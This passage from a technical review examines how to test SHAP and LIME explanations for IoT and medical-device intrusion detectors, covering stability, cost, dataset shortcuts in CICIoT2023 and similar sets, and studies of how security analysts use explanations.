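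The area under this curve approaches 1 when a few features dominate and is lower when many features have similar attributions. A tester should take absolute values before scaling, because otherwise a feature that strongly lowered the score will count as unimportant.

Munilla and Khammas compared SHAP and LIME on three IoT datasets, each with three kinds of neural network and a random forest. SHAP was sparser in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, including all four on Edge-IIoT. On BoT-IoT, LIME was much sparser for two of the neural networks. A sparser explanation is not always better, because an explanation of the pump's alert that gave only the packet rate would leave out the SYN share's contribution of 0.30.

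An explanation method may return only an error message or a list of zeros. To test completeness, as Warnecke and colleagues define it, the tester runs the method on every kind of record, including rare and malformed ones, and reports the share that get a usable explanation.

Warnecke and colleagues found that methods like LIME have trouble explaining a decision when altering the record almost never changes it. In their test of one Android malware detector, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious, a share that was sometimes enough for a usable explanation. A few features distinguish malware, so deleting features easily makes a malicious app look harmless but seldom makes a harmless app look malicious. If intrusion detectors behave similarly, an analyst could usually get an explanation for an alert but might get an empty one for a missed attack,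 because the detector scored it as harmless.

Munilla and Khammas use "completeness" differently. They ran DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to a record that flips its classification, and checked whether it had changed at least one of the explanation's top features. SHAP did better than LIME on all three datasets. But DeepFool tends to change many features slightly, so the result depends on how large a change must be to count. The test is also easy to pass, because only one feature has to match.

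### Repeating the explanation and comparing methods

The simplest stability test is to explain the same record several times and measure how much the lists of top features overlap. In Warnecke and colleagues' experiments, the average overlap was 0.35 for LIME and 0.28 for SHAP, so most of the top features changed from one run to the next. Gradient-based methods scored 1 because they use no random sampling. The overlap for LIME and SHAP would probably be higher on flow records. Some inputs in the experiments had hundreds of thousands of features, and LIME used only 500 altered copies for each explanation. The same number of copies would cover the possibilities much better for a record with 40 features.

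A perfect stability score can also be misleading. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that ordinary LIME repeated its top features exactly in six of 12 settings. When they adapted it to follow the traffic rules, the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575. The adapted version also drew its samples differently, so the cause of the drop isn't clear. Software that starts every run from the same random seed, the number that determines its random choices, will always give the same result, so a stability test needs a new seed for each run.

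Comparing two methods on the same record may reveal a problem that repetition misses. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of feature *i*. For the pump, SHAP and LIME both rank the packet rate first, the SYN share second and the destination third, so *ρ* is 1 even though their numbers differ. Swapping the first two features in one list would lower it to 0.5.

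Agreement in published tests is much lower. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations on each dataset and found average correlations of 0.26 to 0.31. Many of those pairs involved different detectors, which may have reached their decisions in different ways. But even when the team applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network on one dataset, the correlation was −0.14.

Comparing two explanation methods is most useful for finding records on which to run the removal test. The methods may disagree because they compare the record with different backgrounds, so low agreement doesn't show that either is wrong. High agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either. The adapted versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients reached correlations above 0.91 on three datasets, but they used the same kind of reference record and explained the same network.

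### Changing the record slightly

The checklist also requires an explanation to remain stable after a trivial change in the record. To test this, someone has to decide which changes count as trivial.

Tolay's study offers a reasonable rule. Tolay took 100 records from CICIoT2023, half of them attacks, and made ten altered copies of each. The changes affected nine continuous features, such as packet rate and average packet size, and were scaled to 1% of the spread of the middle half of each feature's values. A copy *x*′ of record *x* counted only if the detector put it in the same class and

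|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ 0.05

Tolay kept up to five such copies per record and compared their TreeSHAP explanations with the original's. The top-five overlap in the table is the number of features on both top-five lists divided by the number on at least one. "Drift" is the total change in the attributions relative to their size, so lower is better.

| Model | Top-five overlap | Rank correlation | Drift, harmless records | Drift, attack records |
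|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

A barely noticeable change in the traffic typically replaced one of XGBoost's top five features, giving a median overlap of 0.67 (four shared features out of six in total). Doubling the size of the changes lowered the average overlap to 0.75 for XGBoost, 0.82 for the decision tree and 0.86 for the forest.

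Attack records had more drift than other records in all three models, and about six times as much in the decision tree. An average over all records would hide this difference from hospital analysts, who mostly see explanations of records flagged as attacks. A builder should therefore report stability for alerts separately.

Tolay's altered records may describe impossible traffic, because the procedure doesn't keep the average packet size between the minimum and the maximum. In a flood of identical packets, these three values are equal, so changing them separately almost always creates an impossible record. Such records may cause some of the measured drift.

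Munilla and Khammas ran a harsher test using the DeepFool attack, comparing the top ten features before and after it on 100 records from each dataset. Two random lists of ten drawn from *n* features would share 10/*n* of their entries on average, so a given overlap is weaker evidence of stability in a dataset with fewer features.

| Dataset | Features | Overlap by chance | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
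| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

On BoT-IoT, SHAP's lists overlapped less than random lists would. LIME appears more stable on all three datasets, but its average and confidence interval are identical for Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT, which suggests a copying error. The attack results also leave out the random forest, because DeepFool needs gradients.

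A more basic problem with calling this a stability test is that DeepFool is designed to flip the classification, and on BoT-IoT it did so for more than 99% of records. If the detector changes its decision, a faithful explanation may have to change too. LIME's high overlap could mean that the same features matter on both sides of the decision, or that LIME hardly responds to what the detector does. Tolay's rule avoids this ambiguity by accepting only copies that leave the decision and score nearly unchanged.

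Munilla and Khammas also added a meaningless feature to the data before training, and after the attack LIME ranked it at or near the top. They treat this as a failure of LIME. But the detector might have learned to use the feature, in which case LIME reported it correctly. Changing only that feature and rerunning the detector would show whether the detector uses it.

### What the explanations cost

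The earlier estimate of the daily load assumed one second per explanation. For tree models, the real time depends heavily on the kind of model. Tolay measured how long TreeSHAP took to explain 5,000 records, and the last column shows how long a million would take at the same speed.

| Model | One record alone | 5,000 records | One million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.3 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds | 5 minutes |
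| Decision tree | 1.3 milliseconds | 5.6 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Random forest | 126 milliseconds | 701 seconds | 39 hours |

The forest takes about 476 times as long to explain as XGBoost on the large batch. Its 150 trees could have up to 20 levels, while XGBoost's 300 trees had at most eight, and TreeSHAP is much slower on deep trees. A forest with shallower trees would be faster to explain, though it might also be less accurate.

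Explaining a million records a day with this forest would take one such computer more than 24 hours, but explaining only the alerts is practical. At the forest's false-positive rate, the invented hospital would get about 3,300 false alerts a day, and explaining them would take less than eight minutes. An analyst who opened a single alert would wait only an eighth of a second. With XGBoost, the hospital could explain either every record or only the alerts.

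Papers sometimes report explanation time as a multiple of prediction time, which Tolay shows can be misleading. Explaining 5,000 records took 13,000 times as long as classifying them with the decision tree, compared with 358 times for XGBoost. But the tree's explanations still took under six seconds, and its ratio was high mainly because its predictions were so fast.

Explanation times for neural networks span a similar range. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' adapted methods took about 7 milliseconds per explanation for DeepLIFT, 55 for integrated gradients, 250 to 2,000 for SHAP, and 1,700 for LIME. Explaining the 1,450 daily alerts in the earlier example would take about ten seconds with DeepLIFT and 41 minutes with LIME.

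Tolay used a computer with a laptop processor and 32 GB of memory, and made only one measurement for each batch of 5,000. A gateway, the small computer that connects a group of devices to the network, is usually much slower. If it ran at a tenth of the speed, explaining the forest's 3,300 false alerts would take about 77 minutes a day, which is still feasible if the alerts don't arrive all at once.

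Measurements on real gateways are scarce, and the few that exist are indirect. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) ran SHAP on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, to explain temperature predictions for refrigerated goods. A prediction and its explanation together took more than 200 milliseconds, mostly because of software overhead, and average processor use rose only from 1.9% to 2.4%. This suggests that a gateway can explain occasional events, but it is weak evidence of how one would perform during a flood that produces thousands of alerts.

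Preparing the features can take longer than explaining the result. *A-THENA* (2026) timed intrusion detectors on the smaller Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W and found that conventional models needed 664 milliseconds to prepare features before they could classify anything. A builder should therefore measure the whole process on the target device, from packet to explanation.

An urgent response may not have to wait for the full explanation. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* recommends measuring explanation time separately and computing explanations in parallel with limited defensive action. That makes sense for blocking one unfamiliar address, but a hospital deciding whether to disconnect a pump can wait a second for the explanation.

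### Choosing which records to explain

Tolay tested several policies for reducing the work of explaining records, using a set that was half attacks. Explaining only alerts cut the work by about half but left every missed attack unexplained. Explaining only records with scores between 0.40 and 0.60 cut it by more than 99.5% but left nearly every attack unexplained. Combining the two policies explained few of the missed attacks, because many had scores far below 0.40.

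The most elaborate policy was to explain every alert and any record scoring above a second, much lower threshold. Tolay set this threshold on separate validation data so that about 95% of missed attacks would get an explanation. For XGBoost, it had to be 0.0065. The policy saved 23% of the work for XGBoost and the forest, and 15% for the decision tree. On the original test data, where about 95% of records are attacks, it saved less than 3%.

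Neither mix resembles hospital traffic, which is mostly harmless. Tolay's figures imply that the policy selects about 53% of harmless records for XGBoost and 55% for the forest. At those rates, the hypothetical hospital would have to explain more than 760,000 harmless records a day. Generating the explanations would take about four minutes for XGBoost and 31 hours for the forest, and no analyst could read them all. Explaining a missed attack afterwards from the stored flow record, as suggested earlier, would produce almost no unneeded explanations.

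### Unfamiliar attacks and devices

A detector may give a faithful, stable and cheap explanation for a record that it is not equipped to judge. The checklist therefore requires a warning when a record is unlike the training data, and a builder can test the warning by withholding part of that data:

1. Leave one type of attack out of the training data, then train the detector and its warning system on the rest.
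2. Run the omitted attack through both, and count how many records trigger an alert, a warning, both or neither.
3. Run familiar harmless traffic through them and count the needless warnings.
4. Repeat this for each attack type, and then for each model of device.

Two rates summarise the result:

warning rate = (unfamiliar records with a warning) / (all unfamiliar records)

needless-warning rate = (familiar records with a warning) / (all familiar records)

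The worst failure occurs when a record from the omitted attack triggers neither an alert nor a warning. If an intruder slowly copied data from the pump and the detector gave this a score of 0.05, nobody would look at it. A warning system that checks only alerts would miss it. But a system that checks every record must rarely give needless warnings, because even a 1% rate would produce 14,400 of them a day at the invented hospital, compared with about 15 if it checked only alerts.

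A rule that flags only scores near the threshold can't serve as the warning system, because it would miss many attacks like those Tolay's detectors missed.

Tests on unfamiliar devices should include rare but harmless events. For example, the builder could leave one pump model out of training, replay a drug-library update from that model, and see whether any resulting alert carries a warning. A hospital with a good inventory can do part of this without statistics by checking whether the device's model is on the list of training devices.

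The removal and stability tests also need repeating on the omitted attacks, because results on familiar attacks may not carry over. *UNAD+* (2026) adds LIME explanations to a system for detecting unknown attacks and describes them as broadly consistent after repeated inspection of representative cases. It gives no measure of consistency, so a builder can't tell how often an explanation changed or compare its consistency with another system's.

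### Manipulated explanations and audits

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the tester. Warnecke and colleagues describe research showing that people can manipulate explanations in two ways. Someone who controls the input may be able to alter it slightly in a way that changes the explanation but not the decision. Someone who controls the detector can make it respond differently to the artificial records that SHAP and LIME create, which often look unlike real data. The explanation then shows how the detector treats those records instead of how it treats real traffic.

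Warnecke and colleagues judged all six methods they tested to be vulnerable to attack, though the attacks have practical limits. Most require detailed access to the model or control over how it answers queries. An attacker also has to alter a program or packet carefully to keep it working, whereas an image usually remains valid after small changes.

An auditor shouldn't rely on the vendor's explanations, even if they score well on every test. The auditor should run the hospital's version of the detector, choose records the vendor hasn't seen, and compute the explanations independently. It also helps to edit real packet captures, recompute the records, and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies. This test is harder to fake, because a detector that gave false scores on realistic traffic would also risk misclassifying real attacks.

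El-Mahmoud and colleagues use traffic rules to exclude obviously impossible records, which reduces the opportunities for deception. But a record that no real network would produce can still obey all the rules, and they haven't tested their methods against someone who knows the rules and tries to get around them.

If the vendor allows only queries, the auditor can train a copy of the detector on its outputs and explain the copy. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with two malware detectors. The copy's explanations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original's for one detector and about 55% for the other. That overlap could justify asking the vendor about a suspicious feature, but not concluding that the original uses it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also cite work showing that an outside audit of explanations may need a very large number of queries. A hospital that wants a conclusive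 audit should make sure the purchase contract gives it the right to examine the model itself.

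## Checking whether the detector learned the attack or the test bed

An explanation can be faithful, stable and quick to compute but still be useless outside the laboratory. Suppose a builder trains the pump's detector on a dataset where each harmless record covers 10 packets and each flood record covers 100. The detector could learn to alert on any record that covers 100 packets. SHAP would then correctly rank the number of packets first, and an analyst would probably take that as a sign of a flood. But a hospital has to use one record length for all its traffic, because it doesn't know in advance which traffic is hostile. The detector would miss every flood if that length were 10 packets, and would flag every healthy pump if it were 100.

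The makers of two widely used public datasets set their record lengths this way. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the attack. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) reports that Arp and colleagues surveyed thirty papers from leading security venues in 2022 and listed the papers' recurring pitfalls, including spurious correlations. Also in 2022, Jacobs and colleagues used their surrogate-tree tool, Trustee, to find shortcuts in published detectors.

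A builder can look for shortcuts in five steps: remove duplicates, split the data by device and time, remove suspect features, test on another network, and have an expert review the top features. Each step requires knowing how the dataset was created.

### How three public datasets came about

*CICIoT2023* (Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) describes a smart-home laboratory in Canada with 105 real devices, such as cameras, speakers and smart plugs. Seven Raspberry Pi computers carried out 33 types of attack, each in its own experiment. The team recorded 16 hours of harmless traffic with no attack running. They labelled everything in an attack recording as that attack, so a camera's routine traffic during a flood is labelled as part of the flood.

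Software then computed features such as packet rate, flag counts and packet lengths, and averaged them over windows of consecutive packets. Windows held 10 packets for harmless traffic, scans, spoofing, web attacks and password guessing, and 100 for floods, including those from the Mirai malware. The larger windows reduced the huge number of flood rows. A review, *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, calls CICIoT2023 "the most ecologically valid general-purpose IoT IDS benchmark available today". Real devices make the recordings more realistic, but processing can still add an artefact afterwards.

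*CICIoMT2024* (Dadkhah, Neto and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical dataset from the same institute. The dataset has 25 real devices, including Bluetooth heart-rate and oxygen sensors, and 15 simulated ones. The infusion pump is simulated by a program that publishes a value between 10 and 100 millilitres every four minutes. Raspberry Pis attacked the Wi-Fi devices, a script flooded the MQTT broker, and a computer wrote junk data to the Bluetooth devices until three of the wearables shut down. The feature tables again use windows of 10 or 100 packets, depending on the label.

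WUSTL-EHMS-2020 is much smaller, with about 16,000 records, and combines traffic with patient measurements. Its hardware included a real sensor board for heart and blood-oxygen readings, connected to a gateway on a Windows computer. An attacker sat between the gateway and the server. The dataset's page at Washington University in St. Louis (WUSTL) lists 44 features, 35 of which describe network flows.

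According to that page, the "spoofing" attack only reads packets, while a second attack, data injection, changes them. Reading a packet does not change the patient's heart rate, so if a detector trained on this dataset used heart rate to recognise spoofing, it might have learned who was wearing the sensors that day. Siqueira and colleagues found that patient signals are crucial for detecting spoofing, but anyone applying that finding to this dataset would first need to check for this problem.

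### Removing duplicates

Tolay found that 54.8% of the 46.8 million rows in CICIoT2023 were exact duplicates across all 39 features. If a builder randomly assigns 80% of rows to training, a test row with one duplicate has an 80% chance of also appearing in the training set. With nine duplicates, a match is almost certain. The detector can then score well on the test set by memorising training rows.

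Tolay's cleaning removed duplicates and rows with conflicting labels, which cut the attack rows by 57% but the harmless rows by only 0.5%. Duplicates in this dataset therefore probably inflate the share of attacks caught much more than they distort the false-positive rate. However, real floods do consist of near-identical traffic, so unusual records make up a larger share of the attacks in a cleaned test set than they would on a real network.

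Tolay also found 905 feature vectors that appeared as both harmless and attack traffic. No detector that uses only these features can classify both versions correctly, and SHAP would give both the same explanation. Labelling whole recordings may account for some of them. They are a tiny share of the 21 million distinct vectors, but about 534,000 vectors (2.5%) had more than one original label, usually two types of attack. A console can't reliably name the type of attack for those records.

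### Splitting by device and time

Removing exact copies still leaves near-copies in the data. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) warns that neighbouring records from one CICIoT2023 recording are nearly identical, so a random split still leaks information between the training and test sets. It instead trains on the earlier part of each recording and tests on the later part. Tolay assigned distinct rows to the two sets without regard to time, and acknowledges that related rows could end up in both.

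Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect on another IoT dataset, with 3.6 million records and 126 capture files. They trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree model like XGBoost, without device addresses. It caught 93.7% of attack records when they split the records at random, but only 79.7% when they kept each capture file entirely in either the training or the test set. The macro F1 score, however, was almost the same under both splits.

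Even a split by capture file can fail if all the recordings of one attack come from the same few days. In Roy and Minu's dataset, each type of attack was recorded in its own period. When they added timestamps to the traffic features, LightGBM's detection rate for ARP spoofing (redirecting local traffic through another machine) rose from 35.7% to 99.5%, because the model had learned when the attack was recorded. To prevent this, the dataset's makers would have to record harmless traffic and several kinds of attack in every period.

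A builder can check how well a file mixes its labels by counting how often two neighbouring rows share one. If a proportion *p* of the rows are attacks, random order would give

expected share = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) uses this comparison. With equal numbers of attack and harmless rows, the expected share is 0.5. A share near 1 means the file consists of long blocks with one label, so a model that looks at several rows together may only be pooling rows of one class.

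Splitting by device tests whether a detector can recognize harmless traffic from an unfamiliar device. Galal rebuilt an industrial dataset, Edge-IIoTset, and withheld the harmless traffic of one device at a time from training. When that device was a soil-moisture, water-level or acidity sensor, every model but the simplest had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of harmless and attack records classified correctly) of at least 0.988. When it was the equipment that controls pumps and valves, the random forest's balanced accuracy fell from 0.9988 to 0.5083, about the same as guessing. A hospital could have similar trouble if it trained a detector on bedside monitors and then connected it to infusion pumps.

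### Removing suspect features

The "Number" feature counts the packets summarized in each row. In Tolay's files, its median was 10 for harmless traffic and 100 for attacks, which match the two window lengths in the dataset paper. It separated the classes better than any other feature Tolay audited, but retraining XGBoost without it barely changed the F1 score.

This result could mean that floods are so easy to recognise that the detector doesn't need the packet count, or that other features contain the same information. Neto and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Their random forest misclassified only 27 of 9.9 million flood rows as harmless, but it misclassified 14,618 of 107,798 spoofing rows that way, and spoofing rows share the 10-packet window with harmless traffic.

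The second explanation is easy to demonstrate. By the dataset paper's definitions, "Tot sum" is the total length of the packets and "AVG" is their average length, so

Tot sum / AVG = number of packets

A decision tree can't divide the total by the average, but it can combine thresholds on both. If the average is below 70 bytes and the total is above 1,000, the row must cover more than 14 packets. Proportions also reveal the window size. In a quarter of CICIoMT2024's rows, at least 99% of the packets are ICMP (the kind used for pings), and a proportion of exactly 0.99 can't come from 10 packets.

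The feature "IAT" appears to contain a stranger artefact. It should be the time since the previous packet, but its median in CICIoMT2024 is 84,696,417, which would be more than two and a half years in seconds. Multiplying the median by 20 gives 1,693,928,340, which is the Unix timestamp (seconds since the start of 1970) for 5 September 2023, five months before the paper appeared.

The most likely cause is that the software processed packets in batches of 20 and, for the first packet in each batch, stored the clock time instead of the time since the previous packet. A 100-packet window would then contain five of these errors and average about 84.7 million. A 10-packet window would contain one or none and average about 169 million or almost zero. The paper's table gives a maximum of 169 million and a minimum of −1.3. About 4.4% of the rows come from 10-packet windows, so the standard deviation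 would be 17.8 million, which matches the table. The table for CICIoT2023 shows the same pattern, with values that correspond to dates in 2022.

If this reconstruction is right, IAT reveals both the window length and the approximate recording date. Neto and colleagues removed the timestamp because it doesn't describe network behaviour, but a version of it may remain in IAT. A builder can check this by recomputing the gaps from the original packet files.

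Releases of the data also differ, so a builder who deletes a column because of someone else's audit may miss the problem. In Neto and colleagues' table, Number is 9.5 for at least half the rows and never exceeds 15, so the files that Tolay used must define it differently.

The more reliable fix is to recompute all the features with the same window for every class. *CICIoMT2024 + IoMT-TrafficData*, which combines two medical datasets, uses 100-packet windows throughout, but quiet devices fill these slowly. If each message from the simulated pump took three packets, filling one window would take more than two hours. Windows of equal duration suit a hospital better. *Cyber Attacks Detection in IoT Networks* describes the institute's 2025 industrial dataset, which uses 10-second windows for both harmless and attack traffic.

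Shortcuts can also come from the way software writes a file. In Edge-IIoTset, a zero marks a field that a packet doesn't have. Galal found that in some columns the zero appears as "0" in the files of harmless traffic and "0.0" in the attack files, or the reverse. Users following the dataset's instructions treat seven of these columns as categories, so "0" and "0.0" become different values. Any one of four of these columns was enough to identify every attack from this formatting difference alone. Five of six standard models reached 100% accuracy. After Galal corrected the fault, macro F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.95.

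Galal's main test is simple and works on any categorical column. It measures the share of rows whose value occurs under only one label. A share of 1 means that the column's value alone determines the label. The builder has to read the columns as text, because ordinary data software converts "0.0" to 0 and erases formatting differences that can reveal the label.

The builder should remove related features as a group, because removing suspect features one at a time often proves little. Roy and Minu found that one machine had sent 99.5% of the attack records other than ARP spoofing, but deleting device addresses lowered LightGBM's macro F1 score only from 88.4% to 88.1%. The score rose to 92.6% when they also deleted port numbers and application details, though that gain is uncertain because results varied by about eight points across their three splits. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient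 Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* reports a similar case, in which removing three top-ranked features changed a tree's F1 score on CICIoT2023 from 99.76% to 99.82%.

Removing features can also reveal that the detector never recognised an attack. In Roy and Minu's tests, the detector caught 27.8% of DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its controller through ordinary name lookups, but caught none once only traffic statistics remained. They attribute the drop to the detector having memorised attacker addresses, but they also removed ports and application details, so the loss of any of these could have caused it.

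A feature can involve an address without being a shortcut. For example, the fact that a pump has not contacted a particular address before is meaningful on any network, while the attacker's address in a laboratory is useless in a hospital.

### Testing on another network

The most direct test is to train the detector on one network and run it on another without retraining. In *A Systematic Review of Intrusion Detection Systems for IoMT*, Adohinzin and Harrath (2026) analysed 53 papers on medical-device detectors and found impressive results within single datasets, but listed testing across datasets among the gaps. Galal describes a test outside medicine in which Hakim and colleagues trained four small models on one industrial dataset and tried them on two others. The models relied on broad categories of port number that were 96 to 435 times more frequent in attacks from the original network.

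The second network has to be independent of the first. CICIoT2023 and CICIoMT2024 come from the same institute and use the same windowing rule. The hardware addresses in the two papers show that all four Raspberry Pis that attacked the medical test bed also appear in CICIoT2023. A detector could therefore pass the test by relying on the same shortcuts in both datasets. The combined medical dataset is a better starting point because it has one window length and records the source of each row.

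A poor result on another network doesn't prove that the detector used a shortcut, since the devices there may simply behave differently. Comparing the explanations for alerts on the two networks can show the builder which features to investigate, such as IAT if it dominates the explanations on the first network and hardly matters on the second. The hospital can also run the detector on a week of its own traffic. Without known attacks in that traffic, the test can't show how many attacks the detector would miss, but it gives an early estimate of the false alarms.

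### Having an expert review the top features

A shortcut is easiest to spot in an explanation when one feature dominates and has no sensible connection to an attack. The connection number in Sheikhi and colleagues' detector and the sender's hardware address in Ashikuzzaman and colleagues' tree are examples from earlier sections. An expert who sees either feature at the top of a ranking should object at once.

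A shortcut is harder to spot when the feature has a plausible name. *Enhancing IoMT Security with Explainable Machine Learning* (2025) applied SHAP to two models trained on CICIoMT2024, both about 99.9% accurate. SHAP ranked inter-arrival time (IAT), the time between packets, first for the random forest, followed by the count of connection resets. For CatBoost, it ranked packet rate first. The paper presents the ranking without checking for artefacts. Typical IAT values in the data corresponded to gaps of years, but this is easy to miss without looking at the values because time between packets seems a good way to recognise a flood.

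Attributions can also hide a shortcut by dividing the credit among several features, as they might with the four columns in Edge-IIoTset. Even if one of those columns ranked first, a reader could take "MQTT topic: 0.0" to mean that the packet had no topic, which is true and sounds relevant. Attributions never reveal duplicates, because the fault lies in how the builder divided the rows between training and test sets.

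Besides the ranking, the reviewer therefore needs the actual feature values, the dataset paper and a few original packet files. For each top feature, the reviewer should ask whether the same attack would produce the same value in the hospital. If the answer is unclear, the builder can take one recorded flood, compute its features once with 10-packet windows and once with 100-packet windows, and run the detector on both. If the score falls sharply with the 10-packet windows, that is strong evidence that the detector learned the window length.

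## Testing whether explanations help the people who act on alerts

The tests described so far need only a detector and some recorded traffic. An explanation could pass all of them and still leave an analyst no better at telling an attack from a harmless event. Only a study with people can show whether it helps, and most research with security staff has collected their opinions without measuring their decisions.

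### What analysts say they need

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches the network and reviews alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in these centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Interviewees used "false positive" for both false alarms, which have no real security event behind them, and benign triggers, which match exactly what the detector looks for but have a legitimate cause. For example, one company sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off a rule that looked for the database command of the same name. Interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

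Explaining the model's reasons can expose the fault behind a false alarm, but it helps little with a benign trigger, where the model correctly detects unusual traffic that has a harmless cause. If the infusion pump sends 400 packets a second because its server has moved and it keeps retrying, the analyst needs to know about the server. In one centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Interviewees complained about products that hide their logic, but they also wanted to know what a device is used for, where it is and who owns it.

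Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 practitioners and showed them four kinds of explanation: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the history of the suspicious file or machine. Between 14 and 16 participants expected each kind to help, while two thought none would be enough. Participants found such explanations useful for checking the model but wanted more context to understand an attack and decide what to do. Some feared that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

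Most participants in those interviews still saw poor accuracy, especially false positives, as a key obstacle to using machine learning. They also found hand-written rules hard to follow when the rules were complex or written by someone else, so hospital staff may still struggle to understand a transparent detector.

The largest of these studies, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues' *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), combined a survey of 248 people with 24 interviews. Analysts who sort incoming alerts wanted a short summary and a next step, while those who hunt for hidden intruders wanted details of the model. Interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts during live work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* similarly concludes that explanations are more useful inside the tools analysts already use than in separate displays.

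Rastogi and colleagues also found that people would accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That should worry a buyer, because an explanation can seem relevant even when the alert is wrong.

### What happened when people used explanations

Some studies gave analysts explanations but recorded only their opinions. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) showed ten people from security operations centres two alerts about a network scan, one from an ordinary signature and one from a neural network. Participants saw the neural network's alert with no explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. They thought this alert demanded more skill than the signature's and saw no time advantage in either type of alert. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, speed or reliance on wrong alerts.

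One participant liked seeing features they would never have thought to check, and expected to work faster by starting with the most important ones. But the second feature on the SHAP list was the packets' time-to-live, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender and drops by one at each router. The listed value of 254 might reflect the laboratory's attack machine rather than a scan, so an analyst who started there could lose time.

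Rastogi and colleagues also describe a pilot in which analysts reviewed ten alerts, with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. The adapted explanations cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. The researchers don't report how many analysts took part or how many decisions were correct, so the faster reviews may not have been accurate.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) measured people's decisions. Its 13 participants, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts in each of two conditions. Both conditions included SHAP explanations, but one showed every feature and the other showed only those that an assistant had selected as relevant. Showing only the selected features raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5%, cut the time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds, and raised self-rated confidence from 80% to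 85%.

Those percentages correspond to 34 and 45 correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of case, harmless traffic that a model had mistaken for an attack. None of the 13 participants got that case right when they saw every feature and its explanation. Accuracy fell back to 65.4% in a third condition, where participants could switch between the selected features and the full set. Fatigue may have contributed, because this condition always came last. The study supports showing fewer features, but it can't show whether SHAP helped, since nobody worked without it.

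*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. In the study, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style.

| What the screen showed | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
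| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The counterfactual did well but took the most effort. This study also didn't include a comparison group that saw no explanations, and it doesn't report separate results for alerts where the AI's recommendation was wrong. Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, yet recommends them as the default for junior analysts.

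The most informative trial used suspicious emails instead of network alerts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product for the company, with 167 security analysts as participants. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the AI's verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasons. A third group got the emails in the AI's order without knowing that the AI had set it. Each person judged 25 emails, including two to which Bono had attached a wrong verdict and a believable reason.

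| Type of email | Number | Correct without AI | Correct with verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the AI said so | 4 | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, and the AI said so | 19 | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, but the AI said malicious | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious, but the AI said harmless | 1 | 83% | 54% |

These rates imply about 17 correct decisions out of 25 without the AI and 21 with it, in about the same time. But when the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group, a difference of 29 percentage points. When the AI correctly cleared an email, analysts who saw its verdict were 21 points more likely than the control group to clear it too. The AI therefore made people more willing to clear emails but no better at judging which ones to clear. Both groups still missed about 0.9 malicious emails per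 person overall, because the AI group caught slightly more of the other malicious emails.

The trial can't separate the reason's effect from the verdict's, because no group saw the verdict alone. The AI group had also read that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, which made it sensible to defer to them. The reasons for the false "harmless" verdicts were adapted from those for similar harmless emails, so they were plausible but unfaithful by design. A faithful account of a real mistake might have helped people notice it.

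Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the AI judges harmless, which would account for most of the gain in malicious emails found per minute. But nobody would then catch the malicious emails the AI missed, and analysts in the trial still caught 54% of those. A hospital might accept such misses when filtering junk mail but not when monitoring infusion pumps.

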